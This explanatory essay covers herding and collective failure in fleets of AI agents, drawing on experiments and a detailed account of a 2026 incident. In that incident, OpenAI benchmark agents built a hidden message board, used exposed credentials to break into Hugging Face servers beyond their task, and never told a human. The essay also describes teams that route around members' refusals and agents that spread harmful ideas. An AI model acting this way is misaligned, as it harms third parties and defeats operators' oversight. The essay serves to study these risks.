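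When Hashemi and colleagues made the models' output less random by lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, the average divergence of the models that answered directly rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four cut the average across all 13 models from 1.19 to 0.75. Part of the runaway effect therefore came from agents reading only a few songs, which kept them from finding others they might have preferred.

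### Self-correction among people and models

Hashemi and colleagues tested for self-correction by splitting each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checking whether the later half matched the independent baseline better. For human groups, it did in 15 of 16 worlds. The groups' average correlation with the baseline rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with songs in random order, and from 0.58 to 0.66 with a ranked list.

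The models showed no such pattern. Some worlds moved toward the baseline and others away from it, and with ranked lists the average change was close to zero. This result means different things for different models, because a GPT-5 world that never moved far from its baseline had little to correct, while a Gemma 3 4B world that stayed far from its baseline had a lot to correct.

The experiment also stopped after 720 agents. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that a longer sequence might eventually have corrected itself, and proportional copying would produce such a slow correction. That possibility hardly matters for the firm's 100 agents, because they would all have chosen long before the correction.

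### How far the comparison with people holds

The fourfold and ninefold figures come from comparing two different experiments. People heard music and could download as many songs as they liked, while agents read lyrics, picked exactly four songs and recommended them. When the songs were in random order, people saw a grid and agents a list. For these reasons, Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark, and say that only running their own experiment with people could show whether the gap comes from the agents or from the design.

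The gap may be larger than it looks, because people tend to choose songs near the top of a list even when the order is random, whereas most of the models chose about equally from every position. Some of what looks like human herding in the ranked worlds may therefore be due to people not reading the whole list.

By contrast, inequality among songs, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.35 for the models when lists were ranked, not much more than the 0.31 for people. For reasoning models it rose by only 0.19. The models' tastes were much more concentrated than people's to begin with, so inequality had less room to rise. The ranking of the models against one another is firmer evidence than any single ratio to the human results, because all 13 models faced the same songs and prompts.

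### Traders who ignored the crowd

An experiment with simulated traders found almost the opposite. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) gave language models a test that Cipriani and Guarino had run in 2009 with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees earlier trades, and can buy, sell or do nothing. A program updates the price after each trade.

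In one version the price moves fast, because the program treats every trade as informed. After two purchases it has risen from 50 to about 84, which is what the two purchases imply the asset is worth. A third trader with a bad signal should value the asset at only 70 and sell. Because the price already reflects what earlier trades revealed, following one's own signal is always best and no rational cascade can start. The firm's log has no such price, so the hundredth agent can run the script on the same terms as the first.

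In the slow version, the program treats each trade as probably uninformed, so it barely moves the price, while traders know that most trades are informed. Herding can then be profitable. For example, after four purchases, one sale and one round without a trade, the price was 62, but the asset's expected value was about 83 even for a trader with a bad signal. That trader should buy, as most earlier traders had.

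The models in the table are Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, and the figures average their decisions.

| Decision | People, fast price | Models, fast price | People, slow price | Models, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on a good signal, sell on a bad one | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, do not trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade on either signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
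| Do not trade on either signal | 12% | Under 1% | 17% | 0% |
| Trade against both signals | 3% | 0% | Under 1% | 0% |

In an earlier draft from July 2025, which covered three of the four models, Hansen and Lee reported that 56% to 92% of decisions followed both signals and that the share of cascades was at most 5%. The averages depend on which models are included, because with the fast price the share of decisions that followed both signals ranged from 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 98% for Llama 3.

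Whenever the models made the same trade regardless of their signal, they traded against the crowd. In most of their explanations, they valued the asset from the private signal alone, at 70 after a good signal or 30 after a bad one. Once the price rose above 70, that reasoning led them to sell whatever their signal was, even though the purchases that had raised the price were evidence that the asset was valuable. Hansen and Lee estimate that, with the fast price, people's cascades were also more often contrarian than herding.

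With the slow price, relying on their own signals cost the models money. Herding was the best choice in about 37% of decisions, but the models never herded. People rarely herded profitably either, doing so in about 4% of all their decisions. When Hansen and Lee told the models in the prompt whenever herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of decisions and their expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units per trade. The models' default behaviour is therefore a poor guide to their behaviour under other instructions.

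How reliably they followed the signals also depended on the colours used. When red stood for a good signal and green for a bad one, the share of decisions that followed both signals fell from 99% to 51%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded against its signal every time, and Llama 3 often made the same trade whatever its signal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected.

Another market experiment, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), also found that models relied more on an asset's underlying value than people did, and did not produce the large price bubbles that human traders create. But Hansen and Lee point out that its traders knew the expected dividends and interest rates, so they could calculate what the asset was worth.

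### Why songs and trades gave different results

Moving prices remove the reason to herd, but Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which the price stayed at 50 throughout. The models still followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions, although herding would have been the better choice in 38% of them. Apart from the money, this version is almost the same as the firm's problem with equal stakes. If the firm's agents behaved like these traders, no cascade would start, and about 30 of them would run a harmful script every time, as if there were no log.

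The age of the models doesn't explain the difference either. The traders ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, while most models in the song experiment were newer. If weaker models herd more, the traders should have herded too. But no model was in both experiments, so differences between particular models could still explain the different results.

The agents' own evidence explains the difference better. A trader had a right answer to find and a signal with a stated accuracy, which it could turn into an expected value with one line of arithmetic. An agent choosing songs had 48 titles, an invented person's taste in music and no right answer, and the counts were often the most definite information it had. In the multiple-choice experiments, models also followed peers more when they had little confidence in their own answers. The agents that chose between "k" and "z" had no evidence of their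 own.

Following the counts may have been reasonable. The agents were asked whether they would recommend a song to others, and a song that many others have recommended may be a sensible choice. A large divergence shows that the counts changed the outcome, but testing whether they made it worse requires a task with a right answer.

The two experiments also presented other agents' choices differently. Traders saw at most seven earlier trades, and a single prompt asked what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one, which may have encouraged two different answers. They also read their own earlier reasoning in every round, which could have kept them using one formula. In the experiment where models were told exactly how accurate their advisers were, they gave the advisers' decisions a good deal of weight. Models may therefore ignore a list of actions when they have no information about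 how reliable the actions are as evidence, but still follow a large number beside a song title.

One model can behave in both ways, depending on the content. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, gave 1,000 copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, four political posts to share or ignore. When one of the three accounts an agent followed had shared a post, the agent also shared it 82% of the time if it was the post in favour of gun rights, but at most 23% of the time for each of the other three. On a sparse network, where agents followed about two accounts on average, the gun post jumped to 73% of all agents once about 2% of them had shared it at the start. The other three posts spread gradually. Agents could not withdraw a post after sharing it, so the design ruled out self-correction.

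Given these results, the quality of the check matters more to the firm than whether the agents are labelled "herding-prone". Agents that get a clear result from a check they understand may act on it and ignore the log. Agents with a vague impression of a long script are more like the agents choosing songs, so the first few log entries could determine what most of them do.

### Shared documents and exchanged beliefs

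Agents can also act alike without any feedback between them, when they read the same documents. Song (2026) tested this with simulated cryptocurrency trading in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, a talk at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Software fetched documents for each agent to read before it traded. All the agents saw the same market data and could not communicate, and the experiment varied only how many of the fetched documents they had in common.

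The average correlation between two agents' actions was 0.04 when they had no documents in common and 0.41 when they had the same documents. In a fleet of 100, that increase would reduce the effective number of independent agents from about 20 to between two and three. The group's total position also became more volatile, while the average agent's profit did not consistently improve. The agents never saw one another's trades, so their correlation came from shared input, although Song calls it herding.

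Exchanging estimates can also lead a group of agents to the right answer. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues (2026) connected 12 agents in one network and 23 in another and asked them to identify a film from three candidates. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received a private clue, such as "crime" or "violence", and stated how probable it thought each film was. It then saw the probabilities given by the agents it was connected to and revised its own.

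The experiment compared these beliefs with a standard rule for how people might learn in networks. An agent following the rule first updates on its own clue by Bayes' rule, then takes a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' beliefs, expressed as log odds. The rule is called "non-Bayesian" because a fully rational agent would work out which evidence lay behind each neighbour's belief instead of averaging. The agents' beliefs closely followed the rule's predictions, and the agents in both networks settled on the right film.

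Averaging protects against the double counting that makes false majorities convincing. If an agent and ten neighbours are each 70% sure that the script is safe, averaging leaves the agent 70% sure, whereas counting them as 11 independent checks would make it almost certain. But averaging wastes information when the evidence really is independent. Suppose all of the firm's 100 agents started at 50%, ran a fresh check in every round and averaged their log odds with everyone else's. If the script were safe, a typical round would add 0.4 × ln(7/3), or about 0.34, to the log odds. The agents would be only 58% sure after one round and would need seven rounds to pass 90%, although adding up the evidence from the first round's 100 checks would already have made them almost certain.

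The film experiment had favourable conditions for learning. New clues arrived in every round, each agent drew them from its own pool, and agents shared their beliefs rather than just their choices. The right answer was *Pulp Fiction* in both networks, so the model, gpt-oss-120b, may have leaned toward that film anyway. Firsova and colleagues also did not run the agents without neighbours, so it is unclear how much the exchange helped.

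The same process can mislead a group if its agents count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the firm's agents all repeated one faulty check in every round and treated each result as new evidence. Averaging would not help, because the agents would already agree, and after three rounds every agent would be 93% sure that a harmful script was safe.

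## When many agents take a risky action together

In the clean-up example, each mistaken run deletes one part of the firm's records. Suppose instead that one run of the script, by any of the 100 agents, would delete files for the whole firm. The cautious agents could then no longer limit the damage, because the least cautious one would decide for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They show that when each member of a group can take a step that affects all the others, and each acts on its own judgement, someone takes the step more often than is best for the group, even if every member wants only the common good.

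### One agent is enough

If each of 100 independent agents has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that none acts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 63%. With 1,000 agents, it is over 99.99%.

The agent that acts is usually the one that has misjudged the situation most. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse, in which an auction's winner may have paid too much, since everyone else valued the item less. An agent can correct for this error by asking why nobody else has acted. If its check of a script is right 99% of the time and reads "safe", the odds are 99 to 1 that the script is safe. If it then learns that two equally accurate, independent checks read "harmful", the odds become 99 to 1 that the script is harmful.

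Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages members of a group from acting alone. The firm could apply it by running the script only when at least five agents ask for it. If each of 100 independent agents has a 1% chance of asking by mistake, the chance that five or more do so is about 0.3%, and if the script is safe, far more than five will ask. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support the principle, which Bostrom and colleagues concede. The dispute is partly about whether people who act alone are usually mistaken or usually ahead of everyone else. For a permanent deletion, at least, a mistake does much more harm than a delay.

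Correlation reduces the chance that at least one agent acts. If 100 agents each have a 1% chance of mistakenly taking a risky action, that chance is 63% when they choose independently and 1% when they always choose alike. But when they always choose alike, all 100 act if one does. The average number of mistaken agents is one in both cases, so whether correlation makes harm more or less likely depends on how many agents must act to cause it.

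| Agents needed to do the harm | Chance if agents are independent | Chance if agents always choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 10 | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |

Copies that make the same choices are safer than independent agents when a single agent can cause the harm, but much more dangerous when the harm requires many agents acting together.

### What a first mover adds

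The table assumes agents cannot see one another. Suppose each agent still has a 1% chance of starting on its own, but once one has started, each of the others has a 90% chance of joining. The chance that at least one starts is still 63%, as with independent agents. But about 90 agents then act instead of one or two, which is nearly as many as when the agents are identical. The average number of mistaken agents rises from one to about 57.

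Other agents may treat a first mover's action as evidence that the action is harmless, as in an informational cascade, unless they learn that the first mover did not check. They may also treat it as permission. An agent that knows the operator would object may go ahead because others have done so and nobody has stopped them, even though this is not evidence that the action is harmless. A first mover can also provide the means, such as a password or a working method. This can affect even an agent that ignores what others think, because it makes a previously too difficult action easy.

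### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work on its own task in isolation. About 1,200 of them came to share a message board that agents had improvised, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

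Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, one of them a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the three found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text.

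The agents' transcripts, about 1,300 of them with written reasoning included, were far too much for people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, although only about 5% of the agents involved ran on it. The rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent and did not intend to release.

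The board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note in a software store that all the agents could reach, asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Many of them were stuck too, and they began working together on a general way to get a passing grade for tasks they couldn't solve. Some thought Hugging Face might hold clues to how the benchmark graded them, and on 10 July one agent posted working Hugging Face credentials it had found on the internet.

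Early on 11 July the same agent extracted data from inside a Hugging Face server, and another agent reproduced the result and posted it. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours by then, the share taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%, or from roughly 107 agents to about 480, although some may have taken part only briefly. Agents that reached the board later that day joined the attack very quickly. By the afternoon about 60% of the board's traffic was about the attack, and agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

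The attack faded after about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when many of the agents, including all of the main coordinators, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process probably ended their runs. There was also some self-correction, but it happened because a lack of useful results reduced the agents' interest, not because they had second thoughts about the attack. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

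### Why agents said they joined

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and the table gives the most relevant ones.

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how the benchmark graded tasks | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Gaining credentials or access that others could share | 66 |
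| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The investigators did not check these labels in detail. On this evidence, most agents joined because they expected the attack to be useful, though they often had no clear idea how it would help and hoped only to find something interesting to share. Much of what they knew about its usefulness had come from the board, so the low figure for helping peers doesn't show that peers had little influence.

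The agents generally recognised that the attack went beyond their task. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found many statements to this effect and no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the test. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and concluded that it should continue. The agent had already judged the exploit to be out of scope and had learned nothing new about that, so the other agents' behaviour served as permission.

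The agents also shared a mistaken belief that a grader would check how they had obtained their answers and fail correct ones obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so much of the board's work, including the attack, was an attempt to solve a problem that did not exist. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) attributes the mistake to cultural transmission, in which an early agent passed on its misreading along with its findings and later agents accepted both. But the agents had also read the paper that describes the benchmark, and copies of one model may misread the same paper in the same way. Both processes probably contributed.

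Many agents also made sacrifices for the group. Some tried experiments that were likely to end their own runs, and recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent was reluctant to give up its remaining budget but decided that fairness to the others required it. In the herding model of Smith and colleagues, people who care about those who come later reveal more of their own evidence, which makes a wrong herd less likely. Here the same willingness to share made the group better at attacking a third party, because nearly every agent had set aside the question of whether to attack.

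### Refusals and objections

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets. A second agent chose not to use a key that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines, because of the ethical risk, but it kept investigating with credentials it had no right to use.

One objection did change another agent's behaviour. An agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the board to consent or veto. It would have used email credentials available in another organisation's sandbox, which agents had broken into two days before they breached Hugging Face. Another agent vetoed the plan as unwanted contact and social engineering, and the first one complied. Judging by its name, the objecting agent was the one whose success had opened up the attack, so it objected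 to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company's servers.

These examples show that agents could object and that others sometimes respected their objections. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what agents did, and that no agent told a human. Requiring five or even 50 agents to agree would not have stopped the attack, because about 100 were already involved before the breakthrough. Such a rule protects a group only if its members judge independently.

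### The dispute over causes

The impossible tasks help explain which agents sought help. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that had been solved. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them to work longer.

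Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Peers may therefore have helped them justify what they were inclined to do anyway. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the board, so the 90% describes an unusual minority, not typical agents. But selection can't explain the increase from 20%, because all 533 agents were on the board before the breakthrough. The difference afterwards was that they knew the attack worked, had a method and saw others taking it up. They learned all of this within hours, through the same messages.

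Some agents may have read those messages as instructions. One agent with a large budget sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. OpenAI had told every agent to use only one specified weakness, so an agent that carried out such an assignment put a peer's request above the operator's. Still, only a quarter of the agents that joined in the busiest hour mentioned an assignment.

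Training may have made agents ready to cooperate. OpenAI trains its leading models to divide work among subagents through an official tool. When it reviewed past training, it found that agents had occasionally improvised their own communication channels even with the tool switched off, and that training had reinforced this. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, increased sharply. OpenAI believes that the habit generalised from using the collaboration tool.

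This explanation is plausible, but it relies on a review of past training, not a comparison of models trained with and without the tool. Anderson notes that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate runs in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Similar training at Anthropic might explain that, but so might a more general tendency of capable agents to use whatever help they find.

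The shared model made cooperation easier. Agents immediately understood very terse messages, which Wijk and colleagues suggest may be because copies working on similar tasks had so much in common. Two agents also invented personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, apparently independently. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part too, so the attack did not depend on every agent having the same model. A shared model also cannot explain the timing, since the agents had been running on the same models the day before.

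To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, and it had given the agents only light, generic instructions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product, cut a model's tendency to break into out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the earlier level. This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because OpenAI changed the conditions and measured the result. But the experiments measured a model's tendency, which may be different when hundreds of copies have already joined an attack.

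OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers, but some of these conditions were not rare. Agents had used an improvised board during training since May, and when OpenAI replaced the software store on 6 July and erased the messages, agents built a new board within two days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert on 27 June had led staff to the earlier board, but they decided the test did not need to stop. Wijk and colleagues report that agents from other companies have improvised similar boards. Blocked tasks and shared storage are also common in ordinary fleets, although few operators would give agents so much time with so few restrictions.

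### What a controlled comparison would need

Neither account provides a baseline for agents acting independently. Wijk and colleagues received most of their transcripts through a search for agents that had used the board, so they could not count how many isolated agents would have attacked Hugging Face anyway. Some might have, since on 13 May an agent in a training run that couldn't find a file it needed tried to get it from Hugging Face with another user's exposed access token.

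A proper experiment would use a mock company as the target and run many separate groups. Some groups would have no board. In the others, the experimenters would plant different versions of the breakthrough message:

| Version of the message | What it would mainly test |
|---|---|
| An announcement that the attack works, with no method | Evidence |
| A working method, with no sign that anyone is using it | Means |
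| A count of agents taking part, with no result and no method | Permission |
| All three together | The conditions of 11 July |

The separation would not be perfect, because an agent may take the presence of many participants as a sign that the attack works. The experimenters could also tell agents that the others had no special knowledge, just as some of the conformity experiments stated how accurate advisers were.

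Assigning agents to boards at random would remove the selection effect, since agents that weren't looking for a way to cheat would see the messages too. Repeating the experiment with solvable tasks, with production safeguards and with a mix of models would test three of the other explanations. Testing the effect of training would require a model that had never learned to work with subagents, which only a developer could provide.

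Comparing the real agents by start time gives weaker evidence. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and those that found the board during the attack joined faster than those that had been there earlier. But the later agents found both a working method and a large crowd, so either or both could explain why they joined faster.

### Organisations of agents and single agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did include a baseline in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same 12 jobs to a single agent and to a team of agents that used the same model. Ten of the jobs were consultancy proposals modelled on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One was to propose how a regional bank could increase its profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. The other two were software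 projects, including a news recommender for a site where false stories drew more views.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, consultancy teams scored 0.55 higher on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics. Another language model scored ethics by how closely a proposal followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also gave teams lower ethics scores, but the gap was smaller, with averages of 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents.

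Part of the gap came from refusals. When an agent working alone refused, the job ended, but when one member of a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. If each agent independently refuses half the time, an agent working alone turns down half the jobs, but a team of five that works around refusals turns down only about 3%, because all five must refuse. This is a form of the unilateralist's curse, because the willing members decide for the whole group.

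Refusals accounted for only about 22% of the gap. Shen and colleagues attribute the rest to how teams divided the work and to poor coordination. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics, while single agents saw the whole problem. Agents also deferred to one another. In one run, an agent that had written a balanced recommender approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation without pointing out the conflict.

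Teams are not always less ethical than single agents. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank to 0.05 on the consultancy jobs and almost disappeared on the software project for choosing which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, but it stayed at 0.14 on the news recommender. The GPT models mostly showed no gap, but this is hard to interpret because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to follow the format for sending emails.

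These results support the view that tests of single agents can miss how a group will behave. They are weaker evidence about copying, because the teams differed from the single agents in their roles and division of labour as well as in being able to see one another's work. The operator also designed the teams and set their goals, whereas OpenAI's agents formed a group nobody had planned.

### Ideas that spread between agents

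Hugging Face's attackers passed on a goal as well as a method, which raises the question of how easily a harmful goal can spread through a fleet. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ideas that cause agents who adopt them to pass them on. In one setting, six agents shared a coding project, and one was told to promote a cause by private message. Some causes were benign, such as the welfare of whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over humans. Another model repeatedly rewrote the instructions and kept the versions that spread best.

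Harmful causes spread less readily than benign ones, and their spread depended heavily on the model. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model adopted the cause of AI supremacy, while those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Some Gemini agents stopped their assigned work and discussed "purging" agents that had not joined. But actions that could cause serious harm were rare, and the most worrying kind occurred in only 1 of 20 trials. Ideas spread poorly when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to persuade the rest.

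A second setting tested whether an idea could spread further. Agents met in pairs and remembered nothing from each meeting except what they had written to files. If each meeting passes on the idea with probability p, it tends to spread when every agent that holds it meets more than 1/p others. Agents that had written the idea into their own standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, so two meetings each would be enough. Those that had stored it in an ordinary file passed it on in only 17%, so they would need about six. The ideas often changed as they spread. For example, a message about the dominance of American technology turned into one about the kind of computer the agents ran on.

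As a defence, Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to an agent's standing instructions warning of self-spreading ideas, and infections fell to zero. The warning still worked when they searched for messages that could defeat it, and warned agents sometimes persuaded the sender to drop the idea. Agents with work to do also spread ideas less, mainly because the work distracted them. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, the researchers found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence that any had been very successful. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

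The Hugging Face case may be harder to prevent because OpenAI's agents received messages that promised help with the tasks they were stuck on. In most of these experiments, a message asked agents to take up something unrelated to their work, and a warning helped them recognise it as an intrusion. A useful tip does not look like an intrusion, and an agent with an impossible task has no progress of its own to distract it from the message. The warning might still have worked, since OpenAI found that production instructions and software greatly reduced a model's tendency to break into other systems. But Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test the warning against a message that offered agents a way to finish their own work.

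## When agents hold back or leave it to others

A group can also cause harm by failing to act. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents joined an attack that many of them recognised as outside their task, and none told a human. One possible cause of such silence is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act.

Suppose several of the firm's agents have read the clean-up script closely and found a command that would destroy needed records. A single warning would lead the firm's staff to withdraw the script. But an agent has to interrupt its own work to send a warning, and someone has to read it. Each agent wants the firm to be warned but would rather another agent did it.

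### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this kind of situation in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. N agents each decide whether to send a warning, without seeing what the others do. If at least one sends it, every agent receives U, and if nobody does, they all receive nothing. An agent that sends a warning loses K, which is smaller than U, so it ends up with U − K whatever the others do.

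If exactly one agent sends a warning, no agent can do better by changing its choice. But any of the N agents could be the one, and nothing tells identical agents which of them it should be. If they all follow the same rule, the only stable rule is random, with each agent staying silent with some probability q. An agent will leave its choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to it. The chance that at least one of the other N−1 agents sends a warning is 1 − q^(N−1), so this requires U − K = U(1 − q^(N−1)), which gives

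q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)).

The chance that nobody sends a warning is then q^N. In the table, a warning costs a tenth of what it saves.

| Agents that know of the fault | Chance that a given agent sends a warning | Chance that nobody does | Average number of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 68% | 3% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 23% | 8% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2% | 10% | 2.3 |

Adding witnesses makes it more likely that nobody speaks up, although the chance never exceeds 10% when giving a warning is such a small burden. If that burden were half the loss the warning prevented, ten agents would all stay silent 46% of the time.

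Experiments with people support only part of this. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), these experiments find that each person volunteers less in a larger group, but typically don't find that help becomes less likely overall.

*Coopshift* (2026) and *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) both test language models on the game with the payoffs written out. Such tests can measure how a model plays when it knows the rules, but an agent in a working fleet must first notice that someone ought to send a warning.

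### Why a shared goal is not enough

Diekmann's players each consider only their own cost, so agents that all want the best for the firm might seem immune to the problem. Suppose the operator writes one rule for all N copies, under which each stays silent with probability q. The firm gains U once if at least one warning arrives, and pays K for every warning. On average the rule is worth

U(1 − q^N) − NK(1 − q).

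This is largest when q^(N−1) = K/U, the same equation as before. One more warning is worth U to the firm only if every other agent stays silent, and it costs K either way. A self-interested agent in Diekmann's game makes the same comparison. The 8% chance that all ten agents stay silent is therefore the best the firm can do, even with unselfish agents, if all ten follow one rule and only chance can make them behave differently.

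Naming one responsible agent removes the problem. If U is 10 and K is 1, the best random rule is worth 7.0 to the firm with ten agents and 6.7 with 100. Telling one agent to send the warning and the others not to is worth 9 in a fleet of any size, provided the named agent always sends it. If it failed one time in ten, the firm would be slightly more likely to get no warning than under the random rule, but would still do better overall because the agents would send fewer warnings.

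The random rule also assumes that the agents' draws are independent. If ten copies all made the same draw, they would all stay silent 77% of the time.

### When agents can see that nobody has acted

A shared log can solve the problem if the agents decide in a known order. If the last agent sees no warning in the log, it knows that the outcome depends on it alone, and it sends one because U is greater than K. The earlier agents can foresee this and leave the job to the last one, so the order in effect makes the last agent responsible.

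This fails if no agent knows that it is last, for instance because the firm keeps starting new ones. The agents could instead check the log again later and repeat the random rule. Two rounds would cut the chance that all ten agents stay silent from 8% to 0.6%. But an agent that expects a second round has a reason to wait for it, and other agents may run the script in the meantime.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, study procedures in which agents move in turn and see every earlier move. They count an agent as responsible for an outcome if at some point it could have guaranteed a different one, whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused when two or more agents are responsible. They prove that such a procedure can rule out diffusion only if it always eventually gives one agent the power to choose among all the outcomes. In the firm's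 log, any of the 100 agents could have sent a warning, so all 100 are responsible if none arrives. A simultaneous majority vote also avoids diffusion, but only because no voter can guarantee a result alone, so nobody is responsible. The theorem concerns who is to blame and does not predict what agents will do.

Agents may also mistake silence for evidence of safety. Suppose an agent's check of a script reads "harmful", but the agent hasn't found the faulty command, and nine other agents have run their own checks and sent no warning. If the agent assumes that each of them would send a warning 23% of the time after a "harmful" reading, their silence lowers its belief that the script is harmful from 70% to 48%. If they would in fact never send one, their silence is uninformative and the belief should stay at 70%.

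Agents may all wait even when they can see the danger growing. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams of up to nine copies, with one reward for the whole team, and tested it at ten points during training. In one game, a crew of eight was short of air, and two members had to leave and die so that the other six could survive. In the first nine tests, a total of 270 runs, enough agents left in time. Early in training, the more common mistake was that too many left. At the last test, the crew drew lots in two of 30 runs, most of those drawn declined to go, and nobody took their place. One of the drawn agents posted, "Happy to go if the group thinks I should," and was still aboard when the air ran out on the seventh day. The lots named particular agents but did not bind them, so the crew still depended on volunteers. Two runs of an extreme game are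 weak evidence about ordinary work, but they show that agents can watch others fail to act and still not step in.

### Tests of a bystander effect

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané showed that people are less likely to help in an emergency when they believe others could help too, which is called the bystander effect. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of this effect in working agents. It used the sepsis task from Shen and colleagues' study, in which agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000, which was impossible. Either one agent worked alone, or a manager divided the program among eight coders, all copies of the same model.

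The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Shen and colleagues had found almost no gap on this task with Opus 4.5, so an operator can't assume that the problem disappears as models improve. A model's gap on one task also doesn't predict its gap on another, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on a different task.

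Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find where agents failed to take responsibility. An agent that writes one module may never run the whole program on patient records, and so never discover that the program misses people. Agents that do notice the problem may ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. Both failures were more common in teams, and together they accounted for a substantial part of the gap.

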